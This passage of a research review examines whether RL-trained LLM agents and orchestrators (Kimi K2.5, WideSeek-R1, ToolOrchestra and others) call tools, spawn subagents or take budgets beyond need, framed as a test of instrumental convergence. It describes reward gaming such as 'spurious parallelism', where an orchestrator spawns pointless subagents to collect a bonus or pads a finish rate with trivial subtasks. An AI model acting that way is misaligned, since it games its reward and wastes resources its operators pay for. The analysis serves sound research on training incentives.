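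| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.7 (1.5) | 10.4 (1.4) | 2.9 (1.5) |
| 7B, success-only reward | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, with penalty | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 91.4 (1.0) | 23.3 (1.4) | 15.0 (1.4) |
| 32B, success-only reward | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| 32B, with penalty | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

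The original models had not gone through the imitation stage, so the improvement cannot all be credited to reinforcement learning. The original 7B model made about 1.5 calls per problem on both grade-school and competition problems. After training, it made 2.2 on the grade-school problems and up to 8.6 on the competition problems. The 32B model's calls more than doubled on the competition problems but halved on GSM8K, the grade-school set. Training seems to have favoured calls where attempts would otherwise fail, as we would expect if models learn to use resources because they are useful. A general habit of calling tools would not produce this difference between easy and hard problems.

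Another evaluation in the study suggests that the interpreter was useful. On 59 of the 60 AIME problems, a 7B model trained by the same recipe succeeded in 2.8% of attempts without the interpreter and 17.7% with it. That model averaged only 1.6 calls, however, so the result doesn't show what a fifth or an eighth call adds.

Part of the rise in tool calls may be wasted effort. The 7B model reached 23.3% accuracy on AIME 2025, so more than three quarters of its attempts failed. A failed attempt gets a reward of −1 whether it makes two interpreter calls or sixteen. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to stop early on a problem it cannot solve, and some of its 8.6 calls may be repeated efforts on such problems. Separate call counts for successful and failed attempts would show how large this effect is.

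Zeng and colleagues' explanation follows the same logic as the toy model of subagents, with no penalty for making a call. This explains why models make calls that help too little to justify the resources they use. It cannot explain calls that lower the chance of success, which a success-only reward should discourage. The same study found some of these. On GSM8K problems that models mostly solved unaided, access to the interpreter reduced accuracy by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points, depending on the group of models.

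These losses are probably somewhat overstated. Zeng and colleagues counted a problem as simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight unaided attempts, and they seem to have taken its baseline accuracy from the same attempts. Some borderline problems would have qualified by luck, and accuracy on those would tend to fall in any second test, with or without tools. Luck cannot explain the largest losses, such as the 49-point drop for Llama-3.2-3B, which was probably bad at using the interpreter.

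### How many of the added calls could the model do without?

Zeng and colleagues tried two remedies for unnecessary calls. The first was further training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers, except that the correct attempts with the fewest calls in a group kept the full reward. On GSM8K, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 and its accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that most of its calls on easy problems were unnecessary.

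The competition results are harder to interpret. The 7B model lost 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and gained 0.8 on AIME 2025 while making far fewer calls on both. Each test has only 30 problems, so 4.2 points is little more than one problem. The penalty may have removed mostly useless calls, or some useful ones too.

Retraining a model to make fewer calls also does not show that the earlier model did not need them. With further training, a model can learn to do without the interpreter what it previously used the interpreter for, so a call may have been useful to the old model but unnecessary for the new one. The classifier experiment by Sun and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, but they ran it on models without this kind of success-only training.

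The size of the reduction is uncertain. Averaged over the three tests, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 with the success-only reward to 1.7 with the penalised one. In separate experiments with the penalised reward, the average was 4.7 calls, only 8% below the success-only model, at the same group size of 32 that Zeng and colleagues describe for their main penalty run. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the larger reduction needs replication.

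The second remedy used no penalty. The researchers took problems from GSM8K's training set, paired solutions that used at most one call with solutions that used many, and trained the model to prefer those with fewer calls. They applied this to ReTool-32B, a model already trained with the recipe that Zeng and colleagues used in their own runs. Its average number of calls on GSM8K fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%, so many of the removed calls had probably been lowering its accuracy. A success-only reward cut calls on easy problems in Zeng and colleagues' own 32B run, but ReTool-32B's starting average of 2.5 shows that this does not always happen. Qwen3-8B benefited less from the same training. Its accuracy rose on two of the three tests but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024.

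### A fall on chart questions

*OpenThinkIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result with a similar reward. (This is a different group from the Su and colleagues who trained *ToolOrchestra*.) They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, using tools that read text, mark points, draw reference lines and enlarge parts of the image. The model first imitated 1,471 examples with tool calls, mixed with an equal number of text-only examples. They then trained it with GRPO for 500 steps on about 14,500 questions.

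The published reward is +1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. One sentence in the paper describes the reward as also depending on intermediate tool outputs, but the formula has no term for them and no penalty for tool calls. If the training run used this formula, it rewarded only success.

Tool use started at about 0.63 calls per question and fell to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 steps. Over the whole run, the average response grew from 66 tokens to about 85. The model's final accuracy on the test questions was 59.4%, compared with 45.7% after imitation alone.

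Su and colleagues attribute the fall to the model learning to save tools for the questions where they help. That may be partly true, but nothing in the reward favours making fewer calls. If calls had not affected success, the reward would not have pushed their number up or down. A steep fall suggests that attempts with calls succeeded less often than attempts without them, perhaps because a small model made malformed requests or misread the results. The fall could also be drift, which GRPO can produce when different behaviours succeed equally often.

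A comparison with text-only training makes it harder to interpret the low rate of tool calls as efficiency. A version trained without the tools' visual output scored 51.6%, 7.8 points below the full system. But at 0.11 calls per question, at most about one question in nine involves a tool. If the model called tools equally rarely on the test, tool calls could explain the whole gap only if they turned about 70% of the questions where they were used from wrong to right. Some of the benefit more likely came from what the model learned early in training, when it still used tools often.

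### When the model hardly tries its tools

In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report low tool use by a larger vision model. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B tools to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images, with a limit of 10 tool turns. They trained one version using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and a small additional reward for following the required format. This version stayed near one tool call per question. In the paper's examples, it often guesses from the original image or zooms in once with no real effect on its answer.

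The same experiment shows how much the starting point matters. Another version was first rewarded only for using tools correctly, for example zooming in on the right region or turning a document the right way up. It then trained on the same data as the first version, with the same prompts and the same reward for answers. In this second stage it made about 3 to 5 calls per question, and Dong and colleagues say that its tool use typically increased as training went on. The answer reward therefore cannot explain the difference between the two versions.

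The version that made more calls was more accurate on 8 of 11 tests and worse by at most one point on the other three. The largest gain was on documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, where the score rose from 62.6 to 77.3. The first version had the same tools and would have earned more reward by using them well, but it did not learn to do so in training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in the model's own attempts, as Turner and Tadepalli's argument about exploration implies. If a model rarely rotates documents and does it badly, there is little for training to reinforce.

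The accuracy gains do not isolate the value of the calls, because the preliminary stage also added 200 steps of training and information about where to look in the images. The number of calls is also an unreliable sign of skill. The model averaged 7.0 calls on the document test and scored 67.1 when the preliminary stage mixed upright and rotated documents, but averaged only 4.3 calls and scored 79.4 when that stage used rotated documents alone.

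Dong and colleagues also tried rewarding tool use directly, with a bonus for correct answers in attempts that included at least one tool call. Calls increased only modestly, and the model often gave its answer before using the tool, when the call could no longer affect it. Because the bonus didn't depend on whether the call helped, the result supports the earlier suspicion that rewarding calls directly would produce useless ones.

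### What decides the direction

These studies differ in model, task, tools and algorithm, so comparing them cannot show why tool use rose in one and fell in another. Dong and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause, because they varied the preliminary training stage while keeping the later data, prompts and answer reward fixed. Their result shows that earlier training on tools can produce heavy tool use that persists under a success-only reward. But the preliminary stage made the model both more likely to call tools and better at calling them. A comparison with a model trained to call tools often but badly would separate the effect of habit from that of skill.

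A model that starts out using tools does not necessarily keep using them when only success is rewarded. The *OpenThinkIMG* model also began by imitating tool use, yet success-only training removed most of its calls. Whether tool use lasts probably depends on whether calls raise success on the training tasks. A Python interpreter can settle a calculation that a language model would get wrong, and later calls can correct errors in earlier ones. A small vision model may gain much less from drawing a line on a chart. None of these studies tests this explanation by changing the quality of a tool while keeping the model, tasks and starting habits the same. The explanation does fit Zeng and colleagues' results, where calls grew most on the problems that the original models found hardest.

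A tool's usefulness can also change during training. On the AIME problems, the interpreter did not improve the original Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, but it raised the trained model's accuracy by about 15 points. As a model learns to write better code, it benefits more from each call, which can lead training to favour further calls. If the first calls mostly fail, the model may stop using the tool before it becomes skilled enough to benefit. The same reward could therefore lead to heavy use or almost none, depending on how competent the model was at the start.

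The limit on calls cannot explain the low use in Dong and colleagues' first version, which averaged one call when it could have made ten. A limit could have held back the rise in mathematics, where Zeng and colleagues kept the maximum at 16 turns. The average of 6.8 turns is well below that, but individual attempts may have reached it. Their results therefore do not show whether the model would have used twenty or thirty turns if allowed.

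The remaining candidate is length bias in the loss, which comes from GRPO's original averaging rule. The rule penalizes long failures less per token than short ones, but it also reinforces short correct attempts more per token than long ones. The overall effect on the number of calls is hard to predict and depends on whether the calls occur mostly in failures or successes.

The changes in tool calls are evidence against length bias as the main cause. Calls fell in *OpenThinkIMG*, whose published loss divides by the length of each attempt. They rose in the study by Zeng and colleagues, who used DAPO's averaging rule, which removes this bias. The bias might still have contributed to the longer text in *OpenThinkIMG*, but reasoning that replaced tool calls would also make responses longer. Measuring the bias's effect would require training the same model on the same tasks twice and changing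 only the averaging rule.

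## Subagent spawning in trained orchestrators

An orchestrator that rarely delegates has little chance to get good at it, as with any tool a model rarely uses. Subagents help only if the orchestrator writes clear assignments and can make sense of the results, so an orchestrator with little practice may do better working alone. Training that rewards only success can then reinforce working alone before the orchestrator has learned to delegate.

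Moonshot AI encountered this problem when training Kimi K2.5 and addressed it by rewarding the orchestrator for spawning subagents. That deliberate push toward heavy spawning makes Kimi K2.5 hard to use as a test of the instrumental convergence thesis. WideSeek-R1, a much smaller system, comes closer to testing what happens when only success is rewarded, and its developers published subagent counts from before and after training.

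### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator has its own search, browser and code tools, and two more for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and written instructions, and the other sends the subagent a task.

1. The orchestrator reads the task, then either calls a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that work in parallel.
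2. Each subagent keeps its own working text and returns only its result, so the orchestrator does not have to read everything the subagents read.
3. The orchestrator starts another stage or submits an answer.
4. The training algorithm scores the rollout and updates the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on earlier versions of the model, which stay frozen.

Moonshot froze the subagents partly because the final answer does not reliably show how well each one did. A subagent can do its part well even if the final answer is wrong, or badly even if it is correct.

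Freezing also makes changes in spawning easier to interpret. However, Moonshot trained with small subagents first, for efficiency, and later switched to larger ones. In the toy model, it is worth spawning fewer strong subagents than middling ones, so an orchestrator that learned to spawn with weaker subagents might spawn too many strong ones. The Kimi Team gives no spawning figures from before or after the switch.

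The reward for a rollout is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for spawning subagents, and r_finish rewards it when the subagents complete their assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses, and Moonshot reduces both to zero over the course of training.

### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

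The spawning bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating in parallel and works as a single agent. Kimi calls this "a common failure mode" in the post announcing the model. Serial collapse counts against the simplest prediction from the thesis, that an orchestrator will use as many subagents as it can whenever there is no penalty for using them. But neither the post nor the technical report includes results from a run without the bonus, so it is unclear how often collapse happens or how complete it is.

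This example uses invented numbers to show how the bonus can work and how it can go wrong. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 40% of the time alone but only 20% of the time when it delegates, because it isn't yet good at delegating. With practice, it could succeed 70% of the time when delegating. The last column adds a bonus of 0.3 for any rollout with parallel subagents.

| Behaviour | Chance of success | Average reward without the bonus | Average reward with the bonus |
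|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Delegates badly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Works alone but also spawns subagents with pointless assignments | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Delegates well, after practice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Without the bonus, training rewards working alone more than delegating badly, so the orchestrator may never learn the behaviour in the last row. The bonus reverses that preference, but it also makes the third behaviour, spurious parallelism, more rewarding than genuine but clumsy delegation. In spurious parallelism, the orchestrator spawns many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, just to collect the bonus.

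The Kimi Team added r_finish, labeled a finish rate in the formula, to prevent spurious parallelism. The term should discourage the orchestrator from assigning subtasks that subagents cannot complete, but the orchestrator could raise the rate by adding trivial ones. If subagents finish three of four difficult subtasks, the rate is 75%. If the orchestrator adds six trivial subtasks and subagents finish them all, the rate rises to 90%. The Kimi Team does not report how often spurious parallelism occurred with or without the term, so how well it worked is unknown.

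Reducing the bonuses to zero removes the incentive for pointless spawning but does not penalise it. Without the bonuses, the first and third rows of the table earn the same reward, and an orchestrator that has learned to delegate well could keep a few unnecessary subagents without losing reward. Moonshot's algorithm at least withdraws the incentive gradually. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the effect of the bonus shrinks along with λ₁. Under GRPO, that division could give even a tiny remaining bonus a strong effect in groups where every rollout succeeds.

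### A limit on delay, with almost no price on work

Moonshot also changed how it counts the steps in a rollout. A single agent's steps follow one another, so their number roughly tracks the time the user waits. For parallel subagents, the Kimi Team uses a measure called critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number subagent i takes in that stage. The formula takes the maximum over subagents, so it counts only the steps of the longest-running one in each stage.

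Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to spawn ten subagents, and each subagent takes 20 steps. This stage has 21 critical steps and 201 steps in total. With 100 subagents, it still has 21 critical steps but 2,001 steps in total.

In practice, the subagents would take different amounts of time, and a larger group is more likely to include a slow one. If each subagent is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 30 steps, the slowest of ten takes about 28 steps on average, and the slowest of 100 about 30. Going from ten to 100 subagents adds less than two critical steps, but about 1,800 steps of work. The Kimi Team points out that excessive subtasks bring little benefit if they do not shorten the longest branch. However, such subtasks use almost none of the allowance of critical steps.

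Moonshot limits critical steps in training and evaluation, which gives the orchestrator a strong reason to delegate. With a limit of 100, an agent working alone gets 100 steps, while an orchestrator that spawns ten subagents in its first step can get 991 in total. A limit on total steps would have made subagents compete for the same allowance and rewarded the careful budgeting that Omohundro predicts from an efficiency drive.

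Moonshot also uses a reward meant to control token use, though it may not restrain spawning. In alternate phases of training, a correct response gets no reward if it exceeds a token budget and the model already succeeds often enough on that problem. Moonshot sets the budget once, at the start of training, from the lengths of the model's own correct responses. When the Kimi Team tested the method on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, output fell by 25 to 30% with little loss of performance.

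If Moonshot applies this budget to PARL at all, the most natural reading of the published description is that only the orchestrator's own tokens count. The budget applies to the length of the response being optimized, and PARL excludes the subagents' work from that optimization. The budget could then encourage delegation. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, an orchestrator that solves a problem alone in 30,000 would get no reward. One that solves it by writing 5,000 tokens and spawning ten subagents, which write 30,000 each, would get full reward despite using 305,000 in total.

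### Accuracy and parallelism rose together

Accuracy and average parallelism both increased with training compute. The Kimi Team takes this as a sign that the orchestrator learned to delegate adaptively. Useful subagents would explain both increases, but the spawning bonus and the limit on critical steps also push parallelism up. The team says the limit was meant to force parallel strategies to emerge by making sequential work impractical.

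The training tasks also favored spawning subagents. Moonshot wrote synthetic tasks that are hard for a single agent to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning before combining them. It also added tasks such as large-scale file downloads. The task prompts do not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but the tool description that Moonshot published with its evaluation settings recommends launching several agents at once whenever possible.

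The rise in accuracy makes it unlikely that all the spawning was useless, because an orchestrator that spawned pointless subagents for the bonus and did the work alone would often run out of steps on tasks like these. But the curves are weak evidence of whether the orchestrator needed its tenth or fiftieth subagent. They also plot average parallelism, which can rise simply because an orchestrator runs the same ten subagents all at once instead of two at a time.

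The most useful unreported data would be a curve of the number of subagents per task after λ₁ reached zero. Without it, or at least the values of λ₁ and the point at which the bonus ended, readers cannot tell whether rewarding success alone was enough to sustain the spawning. The table lists this and other measurements that could show whether continued spawning was left over from the bonus or still useful.

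| Missing measurement | Expected if the bonus left a habit of useless spawning | Expected if extra subagents still raise success |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents per task after the bonus ended | Roughly level, or slow drift | Level or rising, and higher on difficult tasks |
| Subagents on questions that one agent can answer | Still high | Low, if training included such questions |
| Success when a cap halves the number of subagents | Unchanged | Lower |
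| Spawning in a run that never had the bonus | Much lower | Similar, unless serial collapse sets in first |

The technical report on Kimi K2.5 dates from February 2026, and K2.5 is no longer Moonshot's newest model. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, cites a technical report on Kimi K3, so conclusions about K2.5's training may not apply to Moonshot's current orchestrators.

### What the extra subagents achieved

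The Kimi Team reports that the trained orchestrator scored higher with subagents than without them on three benchmarks. Its score on BrowseComp rose from 60.6% as a single agent to 78.4% with subagents. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts from the web, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. The largest relative gain was on an internal benchmark that Moonshot designed for parallel work, where the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

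These comparisons do not hold total work constant. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, and the published settings include no cap on the number of subagents. The single agent also failed automatically whenever its working text outgrew the model's limit. When Moonshot let it discard its history at that point, its score rose to 74.9%, closing 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap without any subagents. Subagents may help on such tasks largely because each brings a fresh memory, which can be provided in other ways that use less compute.

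The reported savings are in time. On WideSearch, the orchestrator reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. If the steps take equally long, total work equals the elapsed time multiplied by the average number of agents running. An orchestrator that finishes 4.5 times faster therefore does the same amount of work as the single agent if it runs 4.5 agents on average, and about 4.4 times as much if it runs 20. The Kimi Team does not publish the average for these runs, so the orchestrator could have done either more or less work than the single agent.

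*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, suggests that not all of Kimi K2.5's parallelism saves time. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once of the models compared, but its time saving from parallelism was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer at once. Waiting and repeated work are possible reasons. The test compares finished models from different companies, so it cannot show whether PARL caused the difference.

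One of the Kimi Team's own examples comes close to unnecessary use of subagents. A user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video game footage, split across 32 files. The orchestrator spawned 32 subagents, one per file, which seems sensible and followed its written instructions. It then spawned nine more to cut short clips. In the assignment shown for one of these nine, the orchestrator had written the exact command for cutting the clip, and the subagent only had to run it. The orchestrator could have run it on its own command line. This is a single example, which Moonshot chose to show off the system, but it illustrates how an orchestrator can divide and complete a task properly while using subagents it doesn't need.

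### The run without the subagent

Even with complete spawning curves, researchers could not tell how much each subagent contributed, because a rollout with a subagent does not show how the task would have gone without it. Zhang calls this the non-identifiability of spawn decisions and presents it as an informal observation, not a theorem.

Comparing rollouts with and without a spawn can make a useful subagent look harmful. If an orchestrator tends to spawn an extra subagent when its research is stuck, the rollouts with a spawn will include more stuck cases, which are more likely to fail even if the subagent helps.

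| Situation | Cases with an extra subagent | Success with it | Cases without | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going well | 10 | 92% | 90 | 90% |
| Stuck | 90 | 40% | 10 | 30% |
| All cases | 100 | 45% | 100 | 84% |

The extra subagent helps in both situations, but cases with one succeed far less often overall because most of them were already going badly. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that spawning does harm. If the orchestrator instead spawned mostly when the work was going well, useless subagents could look valuable.

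Reinforcement learning can correct for this on average, provided that the orchestrator sometimes spawns subagents and sometimes does not in each kind of situation. It fails when the orchestrator stops trying one of the options. After serial collapse, there are no rollouts with delegation to learn from. If an orchestrator always spawns ten subagents, there are no rollouts in which it spawns two. Moonshot's spawning bonus restores the missing rollouts in the first case, but nothing in the published reward does so in the second.

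Developers could measure the value of a spawn directly by saving the task's state just before it and restarting from there many times, with and without the subagent. This takes a lot of compute when the effect is small. Distinguishing an 80% chance of success from an 82% chance with conventional statistical reliability would take about 6,000 restarts with the subagent and 6,000 without. Capping the number of subagents across a whole set of tasks would take less compute, but would give only an average effect across those tasks.

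An orchestrator that stops too late keeps spawning subagents it does not need. Zhang collected 84 works through May 2026 and found no method among them that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop.

### WideSeek-R1: more subagents without a spawning bonus

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to collect facts into tables. The same model serves as both orchestrator and subagents, and training updates it in both roles. The orchestrator has up to ten turns and can launch up to ten subagents in each. Each subagent has up to 20 turns.

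The reward is mainly the answer's item F1 score, which combines the share of its table entries that are correct with the share of required entries it includes. Correct formatting adds 0.1, using a web tool at least once in the rollout adds 0.05, and excessive length subtracts up to 0.1. Xu and colleagues do not reward spawning directly, but only subagents have web tools, so the orchestrator must spawn at least one to get the 0.05 bonus. Spawning more does not increase that bonus.

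The length penalty is unlikely to limit the number of subagents either. It reaches its maximum at a length of 5,000. If it counted everything the subagents wrote, almost every rollout would presumably exceed that length and receive the full penalty, regardless of how many subagents it had.

The table compares the model before and after training. The single-agent version trained on the same data with the same tools.

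| Average per task | Single agent, before | Single agent, after | With subagents, before | With subagents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item F1 on WideSearch (%) | 20.1 | 28.1 | 31.2 | 40.0 |
| Subagents | – | – | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| Orchestrator turns | – | – | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Turns per subagent | – | – | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Total turns | 9.5 | 7.0 | 23.2 | 91.0 |
| Searches | 5.3 | 3.6 | 23.3 | 83.9 |
| Web pages opened | 0.8 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 74.1 |

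Training roughly doubled both the number of subagents and the number of turns each one took, so total turns nearly quadrupled. This is the clearest published case of an orchestrator learning to use more subagents without a reward for each one. Xu and colleagues call the change improved "width scaling", meaning the use of more subagents in parallel. But the increase came from more rounds of spawning, not larger rounds. The orchestrator's last turn is the answer, so it had about 1.3 turns for spawning before training and 2.8 afterwards. On these averages, it launched about 5.5 subagents per round before training and 5.0 afterwards.

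The orchestrator also stayed far below its limit, using an average of 14 subagents out of a possible 90 (nine rounds of ten). The reward did not penalize using subagents, but the orchestrator still did not learn to use all of them, at least within 150 training steps. This fits the plateau in the toy model, but it could also mean that additional subagents had begun to confuse the orchestrator.

### Were WideSeek-R1's extra subagents useful?

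Another experiment by Xu and colleagues, which fixed the number of turns and varied the number of parallel subagents, suggests that the extra subagents were useful, up to a point. The untrained model improved at first but got worse at ten subagents, probably because it received too many conflicting reports. The trained model kept improving up to ten, where it reached the 40% in the table. Training apparently made the model better at using what the subagents returned, so more of them were worth having. The experiment did not go beyond ten or compare the gain with the extra resources used, so some of these subagents may still not have been worth using.

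Training raised the model's score by 8.0 points when it worked as a single agent, while its turns fell by about a quarter. With subagents, the score rose by 8.8 points while turns nearly quadrupled. (The single-agent counts may be unreliable, because after training the agent's searches and page visits add up to more than its turns, although it could make only one call per turn.) Xu and colleagues also paired a trained orchestrator with untrained subagents, and the reverse, and found that training either one improved item F1 by a similar amount, so part of the full system's gain came from subagents doing their own work better.

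Simpler questions would be a better place to look for unnecessary subagent use. Across seven standard question-answering tests, the trained system with subagents averaged 59.0% and the trained single agent 57.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that need only one fact, the single agent did better, scoring 58.8% to 56.1%. Xu and colleagues do not break down subagent counts by test, but if the orchestrator used close to 14 subagents on these questions, most were probably unnecessary.

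Xu and colleagues report that a common failure in training is for the orchestrator to keep spawning subagents without improving the answer. This is almost the reverse of serial collapse, perhaps because the orchestrators have different tools. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can search for itself, so it can fall back on working alone. WideSeek-R1's orchestrator only has a tool for launching subagents, so if it still lacks information, it must either spawn more or answer without it.

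To reduce repeated spawning, Xu and colleagues average the training loss over all the agents in a rollout. Otherwise, a rollout with many subagents would contribute more text to the update and could dominate it. But averaging also weakens the training signal from failures with many subagents, so their claim that, with averaging, adding agents helps only if it improves the reward is too strong. Suppose two attempts fail equally badly, one with two subagents and one with 14, and the orchestrator writes the same amount in both. Counting the orchestrator, the attempts have three and 15 agents, so training discourages the orchestrator's decisions in the second only a fifth as strongly. Averaging also weakens the reinforcement of successes with many subagents, so its overall effect on spawning could go either way. They report no run without averaging that would show which effect is larger.

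### Orchestrators that set their subagents' budgets

The number of subagents doesn't fully measure resource use if some can work much longer than others. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the orchestrator sets each subagent's goal, background information, tools and step limit. A subagent can pause and ask for changes to any of these, such as a higher step limit, and the orchestrator can agree, refuse or stop the subagent.

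The trained version uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as the orchestrator. It first learns to imitate expert examples, then trains on its own rollouts with a two-part loss. One part makes every decision in a rollout more likely in proportion to the final reward. The other part uses the subagents' requests. If a request suggests that an earlier assignment was at fault, the model writes a correction, and training moves the orchestrator towards the decision it would make when given that correction.

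Neither part penalizes larger budgets. Suppose the orchestrator chooses a generous budget half the time, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts but only 50% of the others. About 55% of its successful attempts will have generous budgets. If only successes earn a reward, learning from them will make the orchestrator choose generous budgets more often, however much larger those budgets must be to gain the extra ten percentage points.

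The requests could add to this pressure. Subagents are instructed to consider contacting the orchestrator when they meet an obstacle they cannot overcome themselves. A subagent with too few steps or a missing tool has a reason to ask for help, while one with steps to spare can just finish. The corrections may therefore teach the orchestrator about budgets that were too small more often than about budgets that were too large. The published results do not test this inference from the design.

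Training raised the orchestrator's success rate from 67.5% to 77.9% on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and from 29.7% to 49.2% on GAIA2, where conditions change while the agent works. Adjustable budgets do not necessarily make a system expensive. With a prompted orchestrator, the same design beat a single agent on GAIA2 by 11 points at 36% lower cost per task, partly because subagents wasted less work on unsuitable assignments. But the main results for the trained orchestrator cover only success and overall cost, not how many subagents it created or what budgets it set before and after training. It is therefore unclear whether the extra success came from better assignments or from using more subagents and larger budgets.

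## What cost penalties and efficiency rewards reveal

When an orchestrator faces no penalty for using more subagents or larger budgets, it is hard to tell how much of what it uses it needs. Developers can find out more by adding a penalty for resource use to the reward and comparing the results. Several groups have trained orchestrators and single agents this way, and resource use often fell sharply with little or no loss of success. This is good evidence that trained models use resources they can do without, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because an agent that values resources purely as means would also use less when use was penalized.

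### When a small penalty acts like a large one

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every call. Suppose four rollouts all answer correctly, using 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, their rewards are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.75, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.11, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With a penalty of 0.005 per call, the rewards are ten times closer together, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same.

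| Calls | All correct, either price | Two-call rollout fails, 0.05 per call | Two-call rollout fails, 0.005 per call | All fail, every rollout pays | All fail, only correct rollouts pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.34 | −1.70 | −1.73 | +1.34 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.45 | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.45 | +0.57 | +0.58 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.34 | +0.28 | +0.55 | −1.34 | 0 |

The size of the penalty matters when a group contains both successes and failures, as in the third and fourth columns. At 0.005 per call, the three successes get nearly equal credit. At 0.05, the four-call success gets three times as much credit as the eight-call one. A penalty of 0.2 would be too large, because the eight-call success would score −0.6 and the two-call failure −0.4, so training would favour the failure.

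The fifth column shows the more serious problem. When all four rollouts fail, they differ only in their number of calls, and GRPO turns that difference into a signal as strong as the one for four correct rollouts. Training then encourages the model to fail with fewer calls. On a hard question where tool calls raise the chance of success from zero to 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight tool-using rollouts would contain no success. In those groups the model would learn only to make fewer calls, even though it can't get the answer without them.

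Applying the penalty only to correct rollouts removes this signal, as the last column shows, but it also leaves long failures unpenalized. In the toy model of subagents, it makes sense to use no resources on a hopeless task, but an orchestrator cannot learn to give up early from a penalty that never applies to failures.

### A price on money and time

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su and colleagues charge only correct rollouts. A rollout that fails gets 0, and one that solves the task gets

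R = p_o · O + p_c · C + p_t · T + Σₖ pₖ · Nₖ

where O is the outcome, C the money saved, T the time saved and Nₖ the number of calls to tool k. The training algorithm rescales each quantity within the group, so the cheapest rollout has C = 1 and the most expensive has C = 0. If all the rollouts are equal on some quantity, it drops out. The weights p lie between 0 and 1 and describe what a particular user wants, so they vary from one training example to the next. No term can be negative, which means that a correct rollout never scores below a failed one, however much it spends.

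Su and colleagues also discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1. In the example with four correct rollouts, suppose the rollouts differ only in money spent and every call costs the same. The values of C are then 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A weight of 0.2 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07, so the filter discards the group. With a weight of 0.3, the group survives and GRPO produces the same advantages as before. In all-correct groups, the weight therefore affects only whether the price applies, not how strongly.

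The last term of the formula can reward unnecessary tool calls. If a user prefers a certain tool, every extra call to it raises the reward of a correct rollout, whether or not the call helped. The score that Su and colleagues use to test whether the model respects preferences rewards extra calls in the same way.

The table compares Orchestrator-8B with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions, FRAMES has factual questions that need several documents to answer, and τ²-Bench has tasks carried out in conversation with a simulated user. Cost and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

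| Model | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search, code and task functions | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted to orchestrate other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to orchestrate | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools at about 30% of the cost. Comparing it with prompted Qwen3-8B shows the effect of training more clearly, because the two start from the same weights and have the same tools. Across the three tests, Qwen3-8B made about 12 calls per task, six of them to GPT-5, while Orchestrator-8B made about eight, 1.6 of them to GPT-5. Cost fell by two thirds but the number of calls fell by only one third, so much of the saving must have come from choosing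 cheaper models.

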